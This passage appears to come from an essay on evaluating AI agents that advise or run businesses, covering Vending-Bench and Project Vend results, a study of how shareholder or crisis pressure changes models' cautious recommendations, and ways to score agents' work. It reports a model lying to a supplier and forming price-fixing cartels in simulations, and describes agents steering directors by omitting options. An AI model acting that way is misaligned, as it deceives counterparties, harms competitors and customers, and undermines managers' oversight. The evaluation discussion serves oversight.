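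A manager can't infer from a low balance that an agent behaved well. Distill Intelligence, which tracks company news, reports that Claude Fable 5 underperformed on Vending-Bench. Yet Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model lied to a supplier about a competing quote and, in other simulations, formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs.

Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than several earlier Claude models but earned less than Opus 4.7. Its honesty might have reduced its earnings, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* offers another explanation. At its highest setting, the model wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it ran out of room more often, had to condense its record of earlier events, and may have lost useful details.

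Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) also describes real businesses: seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use. In Project Vend, which Andon Labs ran with Anthropic, the first phase lost money because of mistakes and discounts that customers exploited, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). The second phase went better, but the companies had at once introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and new roles, so nobody can tell which change helped.

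Distill Intelligence reports that Mona, another agent Andon Labs tested in a real business, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and lost money on one event for "strategic exposure". The accounts for that event can't show whether the loss was a mistake or a good investment in publicity.

### What an adviser leaves out

Most companies would presumably ask an agent for advice before they let it run the business. Even if a manager has to approve every recommendation, the agent can influence the decision by choosing which options he sees. Park applies an older distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which tends to go to whoever controls the information. If an agent gives the bakery's directors three ways to expand and leaves out closing the weakest shops, they may choose freely among the three without ever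 discussing closures.

Park tested how far a company could change a model's recommendations. In 20 scenarios, each model chose between a cautious option and one that put the business first. In one scenario, contamination at a food factory was below the legal limit but rising, and the model could recommend continuing production or halting it to find the cause. Park asked each question 50 times, then asked it again with added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. The table shows how often the pressure changed the majority answer in cases where the model had originally favored caution.

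| Model | Changed its majority answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before alignment training | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 after alignment training | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Park also calculated how far a model's answers must shift before it changes its recommendation. If it originally chooses the cautious option with probability p, the minimum shift is

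minimum shift = −½ × ln(4p(1 − p))

This uses KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The minimum shift is 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 99%, so a model that nearly always gives the same answer needs a much larger shift to change it. The trained version of Llama fitted this pattern, changing its answer in two of the four scenarios that needed the smallest shifts and in none of the nine that needed the largest.

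Park concludes that better prompts can't solve this problem, because the developer sets the limits during training. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, since Park used simple prompts and didn't search for the most persuasive ones. Even in the scenarios where the untrained Llama chose caution more often than not, it did so only 58% of the time on average, so its changes of answer don't show good judgment.

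An agent can be right to refuse to change its recommendation. A financial crisis doesn't make contaminated food safer, and a good human adviser might also insist on halting production. But the directors should know which options an agent is unlikely to recommend. Park advises testing models on scenarios like the company's own before buying one, and repeating the tests after each update. The directors can also write their own list of options before seeing the agent's, and ask another developer's model for a separate list.

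### Which parts to score

| Part of the work | Main control | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that events will soon settle | Output control: Brier scores over many questions | Choose questions that matter to the decision |
| Calculations for each option | Output control: software repeats the sums | Decide whether the assumptions are plausible |
| Evidence about each option | Behavior control: the agent links each claim to a source | Look for evidence that the agent missed |
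| List of options | Output control: compare it with other lists | Write a list first |
| The aim and the final choice | Clan control: experienced directors decide | Record their reasons before the result is known |

A company can score an agent's analysis of options by giving it the files from old decisions for which staff have since identified the important facts. For example, a bakery that once nearly bought a firm hiding a lawsuit can check whether the agent finds the lawsuit in the original documents. The company should use cases that were never public, because a model may have learned about famous ones in training. It should score the agent on what was in the file, not on whether the decision later made money.

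Forecasts are harder to score when they depend on what the directors choose. The agent might predict that profits will rise by 10% if the bakery buys its rival, but if the directors decide not to buy, nobody will find out whether the agent was right. A good record on other questions makes this forecast more credible, but an agent that predicts flour prices well may still be bad at predicting whether two groups of bakers will work well together.
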